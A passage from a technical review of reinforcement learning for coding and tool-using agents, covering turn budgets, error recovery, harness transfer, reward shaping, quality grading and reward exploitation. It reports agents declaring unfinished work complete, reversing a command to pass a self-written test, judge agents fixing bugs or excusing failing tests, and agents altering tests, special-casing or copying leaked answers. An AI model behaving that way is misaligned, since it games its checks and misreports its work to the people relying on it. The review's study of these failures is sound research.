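An agent can get more chances in two ways, through more attempts or through more turns in each attempt. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced a measure that covers both. Pass@(K,T) is the probability that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds when each may take at most $T$ turns. If a single attempt at a task succeeds within $T$ turns with probability $p_T$, then

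$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = 1 - (1 - p_T)^K$$

Suppose an agent fixes the date bug in 25% of attempts when it has 20 turns but in only 5% when it has five. Its chance of at least one success in four attempts is 68% with 20 turns and 19% with five.

Zhu and colleagues used four main test environments. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a complete program each turn, sees the test results and revises the program. In BFCL, it uses software tools over several steps, and in InterCode-SQL, it writes database queries that it can run and correct. The main experiments used GRPO with a reward only for final success, and the prompt always gave the turn limit and the number of turns left.

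With the full number of turns, the trained models beat their base models however many attempts both had, up to 128. The same was true of models trained with GiGPO and PPO, and on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. The results were different with shorter turn limits. These are the four-billion-parameter model's results with eight attempts per task.

| Environment (full limit) | Quarter of the turns: before → after training | Half the turns | All the turns |
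|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3% → 28.7% | 49.1% → 55.1% | 61.6% → 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0% → 29.2% | 43.5% → 48.0% | 48.3% → 59.0% |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0% → 2.5% | 15.6% → 17.6% | 26.4% → 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1% → 23.1% | 28.8% → 32.2% | 33.5% → 46.0% |

With a quarter of the turns, the larger model did worse after training than before in all four environments. Its biggest drop was on DeepCoder-MT, from 42.8% to 31.5%. Some of the other drops are small enough to be chance, but this one is large, and the smaller model also did worse there. The task was still possible, since a perfect agent could submit the right program on its first turn.

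The reward probably explains this. With a fixed limit of ten turns, a correct program on turn 9 earns as much as one on turn 1, so training provides little incentive to get the first draft right. Similarly, Kevin, the GPU-kernel model, did slightly worse than its single-turn counterpart when neither could revise.

### Better recovery, but not better individual actions

To compare single actions fairly, Zhu and colleagues took intermediate states from both models' attempts and had each model propose 16 next actions from every state. They scored each FrozenLake move by its exact value, assuming perfect play afterwards, and each DeepCoder-MT program by the share of tests it passed.

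The trained model's actions were better on average than the base model's in only 46.8% of the coding states and 42.8% of the FrozenLake states. Some of the remaining states may have been ties, but the trained model's overall average was no higher. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the quality of single programs, measured on a fixed set of states, fell by 0.097.

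The coding measure counts only immediate test results, so it may underrate a model that has learned to experiment. But the FrozenLake measure includes later consequences and gave a similar result.

The pattern reversed after an error. For DeepCoder-MT, the researchers had a small language model alter a program and kept the altered versions that passed fewer tests. Starting from these versions, the trained model chose the better action 67.3% of the time. When both models continued to the end, the trained model succeeded in 38.5% of attempts, compared with 22.9% for the base model. In FrozenLake, the trained model chose the better action 65.7% of the time after a random move away from the goal.

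An agent might spot damage done by another model more easily than its own mistakes. A smaller test on BFCL avoids this problem by using 191 histories in which one of the two models had itself made a faulty tool call. The trained model corrected the fault in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

The trained model also started attempts level with the base model or slightly behind it, and moved ahead in later turns.

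### How small changes multiply over a long attempt

Suppose a task takes 50 turns, each of which needs a suitable action. The base model chooses one 80% of the time and the trained model 90%, averaged over ordinary states and states that follow an error. This average can rise even if only the second kind of state improves. The chances of getting through the whole task are

$$0.8^{50} \approx 0.000014, \qquad 0.9^{50} \approx 0.0052$$

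The trained model is about 360 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. Given 128 attempts, it has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 0.2% for the base model. If the task took only five turns, both models would almost certainly succeed at least once. Extra attempts can therefore hide a difference in reliability on a short task but not on a long one.

Zhu and colleagues looked for this effect in the probabilities that the models assigned to recorded attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. Under the base model, the average negative log-probability was 10.25 for its own actions and 12.20 for the trained model's. The two distributions overlapped heavily, but the difference in averages means that the base model is about one-seventh as likely to produce a typical action of the trained model as one of its own. If that gap held at each of 20 turns, it would compound to a factor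 of about $10^{17}$.

They then compared whole attempts, including the reasoning text, by adding up

$$\sum_t \left[\log \pi_{\text{trained}}(r_t \mid h_t) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(r_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the model's complete response at turn $t$. The sum reached about 228 for the trained model's successful attempts and 26 for the base model's. Length doesn't explain the gap, which was still 186 when the researchers compared attempts of similar length.

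These measurements fit the proposed mechanism but don't prove it. A model tends to give its own text a higher probability than a different model does, so the 228 mostly shows that the policy has changed. The 26 is more informative because it means the base model's successes became more probable after training, though a model that had merely become more predictable might produce the same result. The probability of an exact text is also much lower than the probability of solving the task, since an agent can word the same repair in many ways.

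### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Earlier work on single-turn training had found a narrower benefit. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on tasks with checkable answers, mainly in maths and programming. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given hundreds. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and training often narrowed the range of reasoning a model produced. Training a model to imitate a stronger one could widen that range.

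Later studies of single-turn training mostly agree. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model, and its success rate rose by 2.1 percentage points with one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they started from, using physics and maths problems. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any problem set. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, 3.5% held up under further checks.

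Changing a small share of a model's tokens can produce much of the gain from training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a base model write solutions to competition maths problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model with substituted tokens solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%, which suggests that training had also removed some useful variety.

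Training may sometimes enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit on such gains partly to the standard method, which gets no signal from problems the model never solves, and argues that a better sequence of training tasks can overcome it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the result depends on how close the base model already is to solving a task.

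Zhai and colleagues tested this with search agents. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 200 questions and gave it 64 attempts at each test problem, with up to five rounds of search. On maths problems without search, the trained and base models each solved 84 of 100. On questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved 81 and the base model 77. A model that had imitated expert attempts at the same training questions solved 73.

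The difference between 81 and 77 is weak evidence because it comes from five problems gained and one lost, which could easily be chance. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shift towards strategies that the base model already used. In their analysis, the trained agent's searches were less unusual than its reasoning about the results.

Zhu and colleagues have stronger evidence of a gain that persists over many attempts, because they found it across environments, models and algorithms. But they stopped at 128 attempts, and the base models in the single-turn study sometimes needed several hundred to catch up. They also didn't separate better problem-solving from basic improvements, such as using the right command format, that can raise success rates at any number of attempts.

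Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so "cannot solve" in these experiments means "did not solve in this many attempts". In the 50-turn example, training raised the success rate from about one attempt in 70,000 to one in 200. For someone using the agent, that is a new ability, even though the base model could already take each action.

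### Training with different turn limits

If weak early actions come from giving every turn the same credit, better turn-level signals should help, and they did in FrozenLake. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded each move according to its exact value, performance held up much better under short turn limits. With a quarter of the turns, the smaller model scored 38.4% after training with GiGPO and 38.5% with PPO, compared with 28.7% with GRPO.

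The benefit mostly disappeared in the more realistic environments. On DeepCoder-MT with a quarter of the turns, GiGPO reached 28.8% and PPO 29.5%, both below the untrained model's 34.0%. Exact states rarely repeat there, so GiGPO has little to compare. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong judge, rate each action from 0 to 10, but its ratings weren't consistently useful as rewards.

The paper's own remedy, BudgetMix, keeps the reward unchanged and varies the turn limit. For each task, the training program picks a limit between 10% and 100% of the usual one, in steps of 10%, and states it in the prompt. All attempts in a group share that limit, and an attempt that runs out of turns scores zero. The agent has to learn to solve the task quickly when the limit is low, and it can still practise longer attempts when the limit is higher.

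Averaged over both model sizes, all four environments and three algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by 7.5 points when the agent had a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three-quarters and about one with all of them. Ordinary training caused the largest drop in the eight-billion-parameter model on DeepCoder-MT, where the score with a quarter of the turns fell from the base model's 42.8% to 31.5%. With BudgetMix, it was 45.5%. BudgetMix also prevented most of the decline in single-action quality. Every test prompt stated the turn limit, as in training, so the results don't show how the agent would behave if it didn't know when it would have to stop.

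### When an action cannot be undone

The ability to repair mistakes matters much less when a mistake is permanent. For example, two agents might each have to make one important decision. Agent A gets it right 80% of the time and can repair 90% of its mistakes, while agent B gets it right 90% of the time but can repair only half of its mistakes.

| | Mistakes can be repaired | Mistakes are permanent |
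|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 98% | 80% |
| Agent B | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 95% | 90% |

A would rank first on a benchmark where mistakes can be repaired, but B would be safer for deleting database records or sending payments. Zhu and colleagues warn about such uses because their trained models improved more at recovering from mistakes than at choosing the right action. They measured the effects of short turn limits but not those of permanent damage, so the size of the risk is unknown.

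BudgetMix may help by improving early decisions. But it penalizes a mistake only if the mistake prevents success within the limit. If an agent deletes a file that the verifier never checks and then completes the task, it still earns the full reward.

### Unfamiliar harnesses

An agent may also learn habits that suit only the harness it trained in. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) measured this with a 30-billion-parameter model trained first to imitate other agents' attempts and then with reinforcement learning. These are its success rates on a set of general agent tasks.

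| Training | ZeroClaw | OpenClaw | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| In ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| In all three harnesses | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw alone raised the model's score by 13.5 points in that harness, but by only 3.3 and 4.6 points in the two harnesses it had not seen. Training in all three raised the Codex score much more, but Codex was then no longer a new harness for the model.

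Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether training an agent in varied harnesses helps it in an unfamiliar one. They made three versions of each of five harness parts, such as the tool interface and how the harness manages history, and trained on 18 of the 243 possible combinations. They then tested the agent in Claude Code, a commercial harness it had never used. On a set of professional tasks, a four-billion-parameter model scored 6.8% before training, 5.8% after GRPO in one harness and 14.8% after GRPO in all 18. Training in a single harness can therefore fail to improve an agent's performance in other harnesses, or even make it slightly worse.

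Xiaomi's agent trained in several simple harnesses, and its skills also carried over to unfamiliar ones. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the team built these simple harnesses because commercial ones contain many instructions that the reward doesn't measure, so an agent could learn to ignore those instructions. Even when skills transfer, agents seem to remain somewhat dependent on the harness they trained in. The agent in *Harness-S* (2026) still outscored agents trained with other methods in two external harnesses, but it scored lower there than in its training harness.

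One controlled study of coding agents found almost no transfer to a harness the model hadn't trained on. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on stored attempts from four harnesses. Depending on how they normalized the rewards, its average score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 0.48 or 0.77 points in those four harnesses and changed by −0.03 or +0.13 points in a fifth. The choice of harness affected scores far more than training did, and averages ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. However, the model improved so little in the harnesses it trained on that there was little to transfer. It trained on only 183 tasks and, in the main experiment, never learned from new attempts of its own.

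### Building on its own code

Most coding benchmarks end after one task, so an agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own design decisions. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) introduces 69 projects of 5 to 15 steps each. Each step is a complete request with a time limit of two to four hours, and it starts from the code the agent left after the previous step. In one project, the agent writes a Lua interpreter and then updates it for successive versions of the language. An attempt succeeds only if every step passes.

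Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, completed 18.5% of its attempts, and every model failed every attempt at 38 of the projects. Xiaomi's MiMo 2.6 Pro completed 2.9% of its attempts, though it scores about 72% on the single tasks of DeepSWE.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps. If steps succeeded independently, it would complete a typical eight-step project only about 1% of the time. Its actual score is much higher because successes cluster strongly. Across all the models, a step passed 70.2% of the time after a successful step and 14.1% of the time after a failed one. Part of this difference probably comes from bad code left by earlier steps, and part from some projects being harder and some models weaker. Zeng and colleagues propose separating these causes in future work by starting each step from correct code.

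Lack of time caused few of the failures. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problems. In another 26%, it named specific failures or missing features but stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left.

These results are consistent with the gains in error recovery, because the environment in DeepCoder-MT shows the agent its failed tests, whereas in Multi-step SWE the agent often has to find the fault itself. Agents usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, but an agent's own tests can reflect the same misunderstanding of the task as its code. While building a mail server, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of a command to pass a test it had written, even though a specification in its workspace gave the correct order. Successful attempts more often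 checked the work against something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program's behaviour.

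## How does the definition of the reward change what an agent learns?

When a reward counts only success within the turn limit, an agent has little reason to write a good first draft, as described in the previous section. Developers can change this by adding rewards for progress, penalties for waste or scores for quality. Some additions affect only how fast the agent learns, while others change which policy is best, sometimes without developers intending it.

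### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can safely add. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which usually estimates how close the state is to success. An action that moves the agent from $s$ to $s'$ then earns its normal reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

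where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$F(s_0,s_1) + \gamma F(s_1,s_2) + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T) = -\Phi(s_0) + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$$

When the final state's potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains of the total bonus, and the agent can't influence its starting state. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that tasks with a definite end need the condition on the final state, which designers usually meet by setting its potential to zero.

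In a two-step version of the date bug, the agent opens a file, then edits it and submits. The potential is 0 at the start, 0.5 once the agent has opened the faulty file, and 0 at the end. The discount is 0.9.

| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Discounted total | Total without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens `reader.py`, fixes the bug | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
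| Opens `reader.py`, makes a wrong edit | 0.45 | 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0 | 0 |
| Opens `dates.py`, makes a wrong edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent earns a reward as soon as it opens the right file, but loses that reward at the last step. With an ordinary bonus of 0.45, the second attempt would end with a reward of 0.45 even though it didn't fix the bug.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other bonus for moving between states is safe in every environment. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the danger with a bicycle on a short path. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. If a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still loses 1. Riding forward and back then earns 1 point each time, so with no time limit, a rider can collect more than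 100 by repeating it forever. With a potential that rises by 3 for each position closer to the goal, the move back loses 4, so the round trip loses 2, as it did without the bonus. The example is based on a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

### The same best policy can be harder to learn

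Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents with PPO to cross small grid mazes. They used the straight-line distance to the goal either as a potential or as an ordinary bonus for each step closer. None of the 20 agents with the ordinary bonus learned either maze, and nearly all their test attempts contained loops. With that bonus, stepping back and forth between two squares could earn a discounted total of about 2.0, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. All ten agents trained without any bonus learned the easier maze.

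Safe bonuses also differed a lot in their effect. In a maze crossed by a line of lava with one gap, the success rate averaged over training was 56% with no bonus, 45% with a bonus based on straight-line distance and 84% with one based on the shortest walkable path. The difference between 56% and 45% could be chance. The shortest path leads through the gap, whereas a straight line often leads into the lava.

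During early training, 53% of attempts with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23% with no bonus. Setting the potential to 0 whenever an attempt ends helps explain this. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to −1 at the start and let it rise towards 0 at the goal. Lava also ends an attempt, so stepping into it halfway along the route raised the potential to 0 and earned about 0.5 immediately, while the best ordinary step earned 0.12. Over the whole attempt, the bonus adds up to the same amount whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, but an untrained agent learns partly from immediate rewards. A coding agent could have a similar problem if its potential were negative until the end, because submitting unfinished work would bring an immediate reward.

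This kind of shaping has no effect on GRPO with a single score per attempt. Without a discount, it adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every attempt at a task, and subtracting the group's average removes it. Shaping can help only when different turns receive different returns. According to Klassen, a good potential approximates the future reward that the best policy would earn from each state. Such a potential resembles the critic in the date-bug example, whose change in prediction gave each turn its advantage. When TRACE's turn credits are summed, the values of the intermediate states also cancel, but the final state's value remains, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

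The theorem's guarantee preserves the original objective, which is useful only if that objective is right. Bahrpeyma distinguishes bonuses added to a task's reward from rewards that replace it, such as a learned judge's score, and the guarantee does not apply to replacements. In coding, developers often want to change the objective because tests measure only part of what makes a good solution.

### Paying for well-formed steps

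Rewarding an agent for steps that only look competent can make it stop trying to finish the task. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a three-billion-parameter model on software tasks with up to 15 turns. An attempt earned 10 for passing the tests, 0 for a patch that failed them, −1 for an empty patch and −2 for never submitting. Each turn could also earn 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.1 for a valid tool call and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool.

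Suppose every turn earns the full 0.4. An agent that submits a failing patch at turn 5 gets 5 × 0.4 = 2, while an agent that searches files for all 15 turns and never submits gets 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4. The model almost never solved a task, so the reward of 10 had little influence, and training moved the model towards searching without submitting. Over 100 training steps, the share of attempts that ended in a submission fell from 47.6% to 1.4%, while the total reward kept rising. In the failed attempts that Sun and colleagues examined, the model repeated the search command `grep` until it ran out of turns. Kevin's early trials had a similar problem with points for compiling.

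A gate pays the step rewards only if the outcome is good enough:

$$R = R_{\text{out}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{out}} \ge g]\sum_t r_t$$

Here $R_{\text{out}}$ is the outcome reward, $r_t$ is the reward for turn $t$ and $g$ is the threshold. With $g = 0$, the agent must submit a patch that changes something. The endless search now earns −2 and the failing patch still earns 2.

Training with this gate prevented the collapse and raised the submission rate to 93.8% after 75 steps. But only 22.4% of attempts had changed the code before submitting, so about 71% submitted an empty patch, even though a failing patch earned a higher reward. The agent learned to finish its attempts but not to fix bugs, as the share it solved on SWE-bench Verified stayed at 0.2% throughout.

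The gate's threshold also mattered. With no effective gate, submissions and code changes eventually fell to zero. When Sun and colleagues gave step rewards only for solved tasks, training was stable but improved more slowly than when any submission qualified for them. Some credit for well-formed steps therefore seems to help a weak model. Even with a threshold of zero, an agent that has made some edit can increase its reward by taking extra turns before it submits.

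### Grading the solutions that pass

A reward based only on test results is the same for a careful fix and a sprawling one if both pass. When Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.6-Flash on coding tasks without grading solution quality, its attempts quickly grew longer, using more turns and tokens. More of them hit the length limit, which made it hard to sustain gains in the pass rate. Reviewers also found that the model increasingly added code for compatibility problems that might not exist, suppressed errors, loosened input checks and changed settings for the evaluation. Such edits can raise the chance of passing a test while making a program harder to maintain.

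Xiaomi's remedy is to compare attempts at the same task when some passed and others failed. A grading model receives the project, the patches and the test results, and can run further tests. It ranks the passing patches by how suitable their approach is, how precisely they carry it out, how little they change, whether they avoid side effects, and how well they fit the project's conventions. The ranking then shifts credit among the passing attempts.

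Let $A_i$ be an attempt's score minus the group average, and let $f_i$, between 0 and 1, be the quality factor of a passing attempt. *MiMo-V2.6* defines the new advantages as

$$A'_i = \lambda f_i A_i, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum A_j}{\sum f_j A_j}$$

for each passing attempt $i$, with both sums taken over all the passing attempts. Failed attempts keep their advantages. With two passes and two failures, the advantages start at 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If the better pass has a quality factor of 1 and the other 0.5, then

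$$\lambda = \frac{0.5 + 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 1.33$$

and the two passes receive 0.67 and 0.33. Both patches still become more likely, but the better one gets twice as much credit.

The factor $\lambda$ keeps the sum of the positive advantages at 1. Without it, the passes would receive 0.5 and 0.25 against a total of −1 for the failures. If negative advantages outweigh positive ones too heavily, the policy's choices can become increasingly random, the opposite of entropy collapse. Xiaomi also caps $\lambda$ so that a group of poor solutions doesn't get a huge boost, then subtracts the group average again so that the advantages add up to zero.

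With this grading, the pass rate kept improving through 52 training steps, while the number of turns stayed roughly steady and the number of tokens grew gradually. The patches were smaller and stayed closer to the request. The grader favours smaller patches, so that change was expected. The steadier length is more informative because none of the five criteria measures how long an attempt takes.

For some of the tasks that the model usually solves, Xiaomi uses a different method. Before training, an agent studies several attempts at a task and writes two sets of criteria, one for the solution and one for how the agent works, such as whether it checks the effects of its changes. A grader later scores each attempt against both, and the reward is

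$$R_i = R_i^{\text{test}} \times S_i^{\text{sol}} \times S_i^{\text{beh}}$$

If an attempt passes the tests and gets 0.9 for its solution and 0.8 for its behaviour, its reward is the product, 0.72. Another passing attempt with scores of 0.5 and 0.8 gets 0.40. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from a group containing only these two passes, but here their advantages are +0.16 and −0.16 before any scaling, so training can discourage a solution that passed. A failed attempt always gets zero, however highly the grader rates it.

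### Penalties for length and faulty tool calls

Reinforcement learning can make a coding agent long-winded. Baronio, Pan and colleagues report in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (2026) that a model partway through training was overthinking and checking its own work excessively. A flat penalty for length could discourage this, but it treats hard tasks like easy ones and can encourage an agent to give up early, because a short failure is penalized less than a long one.

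Xiaomi's penalty avoids both problems. It applies only to successful attempts, and only on tasks where enough of the group succeeded. The reward becomes

$$\tilde R_i = R_i - c\left[\text{clip}\left(\frac{\ell_i/\ell^* - 1 - \delta}{s - \delta},\, 0,\, 1\right)\right]^p$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote and $\ell^*$ is a reference length taken from the successful attempts at the same task. The tolerance is $\delta$, the deduction reaches its maximum $c$ when the excess is $s$, and $p$ controls how steeply it rises. The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1.

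Suppose, for illustration, that the reference is 100,000 tokens, the tolerance is 10%, and the maximum deduction of 0.2 applies when an attempt is at least 110% over the reference. The deduction then starts above 110,000 tokens and reaches its maximum at 210,000. With $p = 1$, a successful attempt of 160,000 tokens is halfway between those limits, so it loses 0.1 and earns 0.9. On a task the model rarely solves, no attempt loses anything, which leaves the model room to explore.

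Xiaomi found that this penalty limited growth in length and helped the model generalize, though token counts generally still rose along with benchmark scores in the main training run. Cognition trained SWE-1.7 with a length penalty that alternated during training, which Pan and colleagues say was meant to encourage concise output without making it less correct. They list concise reasoning among the habits the model acquired.

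*Side effects of length penalty in RL* found that models trained with a length penalty gave a more faithful account of their reasoning on a test that slips hints into multiple-choice questions. This is some evidence against the concern that shorter reasoning could be harder to monitor because the model leaves out what influenced it, though the result may not apply to long coding attempts. A length penalty that is too strong can remove the reasoning altogether, as happened to a small model in Kevin's experiments.

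Xiaomi also penalizes malformed tool calls and calls to tools that don't exist. It doesn't penalize tool use itself, so an agent can run another test without lowering its reward. A program flags the faulty text. If the attempt did better than its group, the flagged tokens get zero advantage, and the other tokens share the amount removed. If it did worse, the flagged tokens get a larger penalty, and the others get a smaller one to compensate.

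Here is an example with 100 tokens on each side, ten of them flagged, and a setting that doubles the penalty.

| Attempt | Original advantage per token | Ten flagged tokens | Other 90 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than average | +0.5 | 0 | +0.556 | +50 |
| Worse than average | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.444 | −50 |

In practice, the program balances these totals over the whole batch. Like the step rewards in Sun and colleagues' experiment, this is a turn-level signal that a simple program can compute. But it never rewards an agent for making another valid call, so an agent can't increase its total by making more of these calls.

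### Judging a web page by reading it or by using it

Tests are a poor guide to whether a web page looks good or its menus work, so Alibaba's Qwen team has language models judge pages instead. The team's paper *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a static judge that scores the source code and screenshots against a checklist of about 26 items per task.

Ranking eight models by checklist score gave nearly the same order as human reviewers did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But the scores matched only 34% to 41% of individual head-to-head results. Reinforcement learning depends on comparisons between individual attempts, so a judge that ranks models well on average can still give a noisy reward.

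When static judges provided the reward, models learned to write more and more styling code and JavaScript, which raised their scores. A judge that only reads the code can't verify that an elaborate animation runs, and a screenshot shows only one state of the page.

In the team's interactive judge, a planning model examines the page's structure and writes a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carries them out and records the results, and a judge model scores frames sampled from the recording, together with the source code. Planning all the actions at once takes less computation than having an agent choose each one after seeing the last result, and it avoids errors that build up from step to step. But the planner can't react if an early click opens something unexpected.

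Models trained with the interactive judge scored higher on tests than those trained with either type of static judge, and their code stayed about the same length. The interactive judge could still see the source code, so the improvement probably came from adding evidence of how the page behaved. In a separate experiment, a model wrote four versions of each page and then trained on the ones this judge selected. Its score on a human-rated benchmark rose from 78 to 84.

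A judge that has tools can still be unreliable. For tasks that involve building a whole project, the Qwen team tested a judge agent that inspects and runs the code. Early versions of the agent sometimes repaired bugs before grading, or made excuses for failing tests. With better instructions, it picked the candidate with the best test results 67.4% of the time when choosing among up to four. Even more detailed instructions lowered this to 59.6%.

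### Learning from users' replies

The person who asked for the work often knows best whether it is right. A user who writes "no, revert it" or repeats a request in different words has judged the agent's last response. The Qwen team collected conversations between senior software engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a language model label the user's reaction in each round. A round is one user message and the assistant's complete response, which may include many turns.

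The dataset has 125,528 trajectories and 535,737 labelled rounds. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of user reactions were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Satisfied users usually move on to their next request, so many of the neutral replies probably came from satisfied users. Complaints were clearer, with the labelling model highly confident in 81.8% of its negative labels but only 18.7% of its neutral ones. Over half of the complaints were about errors in carrying out the work, and about a fifth were about misunderstood requests.

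The team used these labels to fine-tune a model on the stored conversations, without new attempts or reinforcement learning. It considered training a reward model on the replies but expected a stronger policy to exploit that model's mistakes. A simple alternative is to imitate every response and give the criticized ones less weight, but the result was very sensitive to that weight.

| Weight on criticized responses | Average on three SWE-bench benchmarks |
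|---|---|
| 1.0 (ordinary imitation) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 | 37.2% |

Ignoring the criticized responses did more harm than imitating them fully. A response that a user rejects can still contain dozens of sensible commands, as can a failed attempt in GRPO.

The team's preferred method, Span-KTO, measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. For a response $S$ in context $x$,

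$$r(S) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(S \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. Training pushes this number up for approved responses and down for criticized ones, relative to a running average. The model simply imitates the neutral responses. Compared with ordinary imitation, this raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal set of software tasks from 14.8% to 28.1%.

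The agent's behaviour changed most on tasks it failed to solve. On those tasks, a judge's scores rose by 34.5% for efficiency, partly because the agent made fewer pointless retries, and by 26.5% for communication. On solved tasks, none of the six scores rose by more than 6.8%. A test-based reward would have given every failed attempt a score of zero.

### Cost, fidelity and resistance to gaming

The Qwen team judge a reward by whether it is practical to use at scale, how much of the user's intent it captures, and whether it stays accurate when a policy is trained against it. The table rates the rewards above by these standards. The ratings are rough because no experiment has compared all of these rewards on the same tasks.

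| Reward | Cost | Fidelity to intent | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | Low once the tests exist | Misses maintainability and unnecessary changes | Fairly good, but depends on gaps in the tests |
| Step rewards added directly | Very low | Poor, since valid steps may achieve nothing | Poor: the agent searched until it ran out of turns |
| Gated step rewards | Very low | Still limited by the outcome score | Better: submissions rose, though solved bugs did not |
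| Tests plus graded quality | About an eighth of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's training cost | Better, since it also covers quality | Failed attempts can't benefit, but passing ones might mislead the grader |
| Static web-page judge | Moderate | Covers appearance but little behaviour | Poor: code became verbose |
| Interactive web-page judge | Higher, since each page needs a browser run | Covers appearance and behaviour | Better: code length stayed stable |
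| Users' replies | Needs many users and a labelling model | High for problems that users notice | Unknown for live training |

Length and tool-call penalties are left out because they only adjust another reward. They are easy to compute, but they don't measure whether a solution is correct.

A policy cannot influence the user when it trains on stored replies. In live training, however, an agent could learn to win approval with a confident report instead of finished work. Agents already produce such reports, as the failed steps in Multi-step SWE showed.

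Combining tests with a grader is a practical compromise for coding because each covers a weakness of the other. The tests stop the grader from rewarding code that merely looks good, and the grader can penalize a clumsy patch that passes the tests. Neither helps if the agent has copied a leaked answer, which can be both correct and well written. Xiaomi has its grader check how the agent reached its solution and cancel the reward if it finds copying, while the Qwen team run a separate monitor during training. The Qwen team argue that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so developers have to keep updating these checks.

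## How do coding agents exploit their rewards, and what reduces it?

Coding agents exploit test-based rewards in three main ways. They find a leaked copy of the solution, alter the tests, or write code that gives the right answer only for the inputs the tests use, which is called special-casing. For example, the date-bug agent could make the program handle "25/12/2026" correctly but still mishandle every other day-first date. If the tests check only that date, the attempt earns the full reward, and training makes special-casing more likely.

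### Faulty tests and active exploitation

A wrong patch can also pass because the tests are poor, even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* separates these passive errors from active exploitation, where the agent avoids doing the task. The two need different remedies because better tests can catch a wrong patch but not a copied fix, which is correct.

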